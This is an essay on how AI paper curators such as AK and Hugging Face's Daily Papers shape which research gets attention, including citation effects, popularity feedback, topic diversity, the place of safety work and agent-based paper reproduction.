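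The best argument that the posts add little is that AI researchers have many other ways to find a paper. They can find it on Daily Papers, through an automated account or from a colleague, and anyone writing on the same subject will search for related work before submitting. A post deserves credit for a citation only if the citing researcher would have missed the paper in all of these ways. AK's posts also give readers less than Branch's did. Branch's colleagues summarised the main finding and posted at most one trial paper a month, while AK posts several papers a day with little more than a title and a picture. When neurosurgeons tried that format, it didn't even bring visitors to the page.

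Another difference is that the trials measured what a post does for a paper drawn at random, whereas AK posts papers that he expects people to like. Many randomly drawn papers interest few people however many see them. AK's picks may gain more from being seen, because more of the people who see them have a use for them, or less, because people would hear about good papers anyway. The gain depends on how often researchers who would have cited a paper never hear of it when AK leaves it out, and none of these trials measured that.

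AK could test fairly easily whether his posts add citations. He would list papers he was willing to post, randomly leave some out, and compare the two groups' citations a year or two later. At five posts a day, he would reach the 330 posted papers that Branch's team wanted in about ten weeks and the 770 in about five months, although citations to AI papers are so uneven that he might need more.

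## Which research gets the attention, safety work included

AK's posts give half a million people an impression of what AI researchers are working on, whatever effect they have on citations. Weissburg and colleagues compared curators to journalists, who make new work accessible to people without the time to look for it, but warned that relying on a few curators narrows the range of research that readers see.

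The comparison with journalists is partly right, because AK chooses among the papers on arXiv. But a science journalist would also ask outside experts whether a result is convincing and then explain it, which AK doesn't do in these posts.

Newspaper readers can also switch to a rival newspaper, and AK has few rivals. Komatsuzaki is the obvious one, but AK had also posted 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki posted, so someone who follows both accounts gets less variety than they might expect. Two people picking at random would hardly overlap, because AK averaged about 160 papers a month, while arXiv received nearly 8,900 in computer science alone in March 2024, according to figures that Bagchi and colleagues quoted. So the two probably like the same kind of paper, or follow the same labs, or each other.

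Another worry is that curators spread weak preprints. Bagchi's team gave an example from medicine, where COVID-19 studies that first appeared as preprints collected up to 593 citations despite later retractions for misconduct or ethical problems. Peer-reviewed papers can be flawed too. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 among those that reputable researchers have publicly contested. Flawed papers waste the time of people who build on them. A larger audience means that a flawed paper can mislead more people, though more people might also notice the mistake.

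### How popularity feeds on itself

Early attention would matter less if the best papers always got the most attention eventually. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether that happens with songs. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

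The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Download counts started at zero in each, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. Each song therefore had eight separate histories instead of the one it would have in real life. The researchers measured a song's quality by the choices of people who saw no counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, with the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Neither result would be expected if popularity simply followed quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

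The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with songs in a grid in random order. In the second run, participants who could see download counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

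Daily Papers resembles the second version, because votes affect which papers readers see first. A post by AK reflects one person's choice rather than a count of votes, but it may be a stronger signal. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where media attention plays a part. But the experiment is probably a better guide to which papers people open than to which ones they cite, since downloading a free song takes no commitment, while researchers usually cite a paper because it bears on their own work.

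Bagchi's team estimated how much a post affects a paper's citations, and the estimates varied more from paper to paper in computer science than in physics. The team's model predicted the effect for each paper from characteristics such as its authors and venue, so the wider spread suggests that posts help some kinds of paper more than others. It doesn't quite support the team's conclusion that the same process is at work in citations, with social influence making success less predictable in computer science. In the music experiment, the same song did well in one world and badly in another, but researchers can't rerun history to see whether a paper's citations would vary in the same way.

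### Whose papers AK posts

Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning, was the most frequent author in AK's feed up to October 2023, with 85 papers. Furu Wei had 82, Jianfeng Gao 71, Luke Zettlemoyer 64 and Ziwei Liu 62. Wei and Zettlemoyer were also among Komatsuzaki's five most frequent authors.

These are large numbers for individuals, but the five together account for at most 4% of the papers AK posted, assuming no two of them shared a paper. Komatsuzaki's top five account for up to 10% of the papers he posted. Senior researchers with large groups also put their names on many papers, so AK could post dozens of theirs without favouring them. Checking this would require knowing how many papers each of them published.

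Weissburg's team also assigned each paper to the country where most of its authors were affiliated, and compared the results for 2018 to 2021 with a Stanford count of AI preprints worldwide. Papers from the United States made up a larger and steadier share of both feeds than of the worldwide count.

The lean may be real, but the data are poor. The team found no affiliation for many papers and put them in a large "Unknown" group. Authors reported the rest themselves, and a researcher at an American company's Beijing office may count as American. The US share of the feeds also rose over time, which the team put down to better reporting of affiliations rather than a change in what the two men posted. If better reporting can move the figures that much, we can't tell from them how large the lean is.

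Gender is less of a concern, because AK's feed seems roughly as male as the field. Among first authors whose gender software could guess, 80% in the feed were men, compared with 77% of people who had recently received computing PhDs in the US. That gap is small, especially as the software worked from names and photographs and the comparison group covers only the US, while AK posts papers from around the world.

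The team suggested that later research check whether the two curators favour prestigious institutions, but it did not accuse either of bias. Such favouritism seems the more likely problem, since an author's employer is one of the few things AK can judge a new preprint by.

### What gets noticed on Daily Papers

More people help choose the papers for Daily Papers, but attention there is still very uneven. Du and colleagues collected 13,388 papers that appeared there between May 2023 and April 2026. The median paper got 13 upvotes, and nine in ten got 52 or fewer. The most popular got 664, about fifty times the median.

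Du's team argued that this long tail validates the votes because it clearly separates high-impact papers from the rest. But in the music experiment, downloads became more unequal when people could see others' choices, even though the songs were the same. A few papers with huge vote counts therefore don't show that voters can recognise quality. Comparing votes with another measure, such as later citations, would be a better test.

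The five most common topics were large language models, vision-language models (which handle images as well as text), diffusion models (which typically generate images or video), multimodal language models and reinforcement learning. Their shares add up to 56%, but fewer than 56% of papers covered at least one of these topics, because papers with several topics are counted more than once. For example, 215 papers were about both reinforcement learning and language models.

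Topics also seem to go out of fashion quickly. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers and then lost half that share within a month. Some of this speed is probably due to small counts, because the team included topics with as few as 15 papers over the three years. A topic that small can peak at three papers in one month and drop to one in the next. Some topics lasted much longer. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow written requests, took seven months to lose half its peak share, and 3D reconstruction took six.

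The best evidence against the worry about narrowing is that the variety of topics held steady. Du's team measured it with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is topic i's share of all the topic labels in a month. The measure is high when papers are spread evenly over many topics and low when a few topics dominate. It stayed around 7.9 bits, which is what about 240 equally common topics would give. New topics also kept appearing, at between 19 and 408 a month.

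The exact level means little, because a language model made up the labels without a fixed list, and "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" counted as two topics. The trend is more informative, but a larger sample normally includes more rare topics, which should raise the measure. The page was growing quickly, so its range of topics could have narrowed slightly while the measure stayed flat. The team also did not measure the variety of arXiv as a whole, so the page could have been narrower than the field all along.

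Papers that combined topics seldom found together got twice as many upvotes as papers with conventional combinations. Papers on agents that operate a computer had a median of 38 upvotes, well above the page's overall median, so voters don't simply reward the biggest topics. These findings are about a page that many people help to fill, and AK's own feed could be narrower.

### Where safety research fits in

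In June 2026 the link-sharing site Digg sorted 200 of AK's posts by topic. Multimodal models, agents and video were the largest of the eight categories, and none of the eight was for safety. But the eight shares add up to 100%, so Digg may have dropped small categories or put every post under the nearest large one. If 2% of AK's posts were about safety, only four of the 200 would be. Digg might also count a paper on how attackers can hijack an AI agent as a paper about agents. Safety is therefore not a leading subject in the feed, though some of the posts may be about it.

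The post format may be part of the reason. A paper on video generation comes with a clip that fits well above a title and a link, while a paper showing that a safety test is unreliable has at most a chart. Hugging Face also gains more from papers that come with a downloadable model, and many safety papers don't. Either factor could make safety papers rarer in the feed even if AK has nothing against them.

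Weissburg's study contains only indirect evidence about safety work. None of the most frequent authors in either feed is known mainly for safety work. But the papers on memorised training data and invented references in Komatsuzaki's feed touch on privacy and reliability. The two feeds overlap so much that AK has probably shared similar work.

For Daily Papers, Du's team did not discuss safety separately, but it covered mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to work out how it reaches its answers. Many people who work on it hope to make AI safer. The team classed it as a mature, stable topic, meaning that its recent share of papers was still at least 65% of its highest monthly share. Interest has held up better than for most topics, but it is not necessarily high, since a topic needed just 15 papers to qualify, about 0.1% of the total.

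Du's team has published the topic labels, upvotes and arXiv number of every paper in its collection, so a researcher could get a much better answer without collecting new data. They could count the safety papers, compare their upvotes with those of other papers, and match the arXiv numbers against the links in AK's feed to see which ones he chose. The hard part would be deciding what counts as safety, because including privacy, bias and robustness to attack would make the category far larger. The researcher would also need safety's share of all AI papers, by the same definition, to tell whether a low count in AK's feed reflected his choices or the small number of safety papers being written.

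Even a careful count would miss some safety work. AI companies often publish safety findings on their own blogs, and many researchers post on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on making AI systems do what people intend. Daily Papers accepts only arXiv preprints. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes work involving the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It was published on Hugging Face's blog, so it can't appear on Daily Papers, although Hugging Face runs both. Weissburg's data cover only links to papers, so they would also leave out any blog post AK had shared.

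This probably matters little for safety specialists, who already read the forum and the company blogs. It matters more for engineers who follow AK but not those sites, and who might build a model differently if they learned of a flaw. Authors can reach them by turning a blog post into a preprint and submitting it to Daily Papers, though writing it up takes time.

No study found so far measures how AK's posts affect safety papers. Weissburg's team analysed papers on every subject together, and the randomised trials included no AI papers. A post might help a safety paper more than most papers because many of AK's followers wouldn't otherwise see it, or less because few of them work on safety and could cite it.

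### Remedies and what they cost

Weissburg and colleagues asked curators to show a wider range of topics, authors and institutions. AK could easily try this for topics by reserving one of his five daily posts for a subject he seldom covers, which would give such subjects about 30 posts a month. The drawback is that his followers would sometimes get a paper he likes less. Balancing the feed by gender or country would be harder to justify, because he would have to guess both from names and affiliations, and the evidence that his choices are skewed is weak.

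The team also noted that curators may have commercial interests, and trusted them to avoid conflicts. AK could make it easier to check whether he does by marking posts that authors requested, which would take little effort.

Community votes let more people choose which papers get attention, but success in the music experiment was most unequal when songs were ranked by popularity. Hugging Face could hide vote counts and shuffle the order during a paper's first day, so that early voters have to judge for themselves. Readers would then lose the ranking on the day they most want it, and authors could still ask colleagues for votes.

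Neither remedy does much about papers that are wrong. Bagchi's team suggested more public review after publication, and the 2025 position paper proposes a conference track for refutations. Both would need experts to spend time on other people's mistakes, and a correction months later won't reach everyone who saw the original post.

Software could do some of the checking. Hugging Face's October 2026 scheme uses AI agents to reproduce papers. Abid describes the company's earlier large-scale trial, on papers from ICML 2026, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. In 19 days, 1,221 people using coding agents produced 6,816 reports on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%.

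The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper and a paper needed only one to count. Only 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced. For 242 papers, separate teams got conflicting results. Still, the project found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised something different from what its text described. Some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. In other cases, reviewers overturned the agents' mistaken findings, so Abid concluded that people still have to oversee the work.

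Some of the reports were very shallow. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an entrant called JIghomena gave a small language model ten maths problems as a stand-in for a paper on processing long texts. JIghomena used the same kind of test for an unrelated paper on dividing a model's work between the cloud and local devices. The model solved 30% of the problems on one test and 70% on the other, but neither test evaluated what the papers proposed. JIghomena labelled both as "toy-scale", but a reader who sees only that someone has tried to reproduce a paper could easily be reassured. Hugging Face promised in *Reproducing ICML 2026* that staff would read the reports competing for prizes, which leaves most of the others to the automated judge.

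More careful agents do better. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare papers with their code. The agent could get the code for 87 of 100 randomly sampled papers, and it reported 609 discrepancies in them. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, though it doesn't show how many problems the agent missed.

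The agents are also improving. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model that replicated papers better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did, according to an automated judge that agreed with human assessments. Checks like these could become cheap enough to run on every paper AK posts, though they would still be unlikely to finish before he posts it.

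People can't check nearly this many papers. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for its track at this year's NeurIPS conference. Human work can go deeper, however, and NeurIPS's blog post about the track, also titled *MLRC 2026*, warned against calling a paper simply reproducible or not. A badge on Daily Papers would have to show which claims an agent had tested and at what scale, and many readers would probably look only at the colour.

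Reproducing papers also does little to spread attention if people choose which ones to reproduce. Hugging Face told participants to browse for interesting papers, so well-known papers may well have received more checks. It could assign papers at random instead, though some volunteers would be less enthusiastic. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce some safety research, because they can't repeat a test on a model that its developer has not released.
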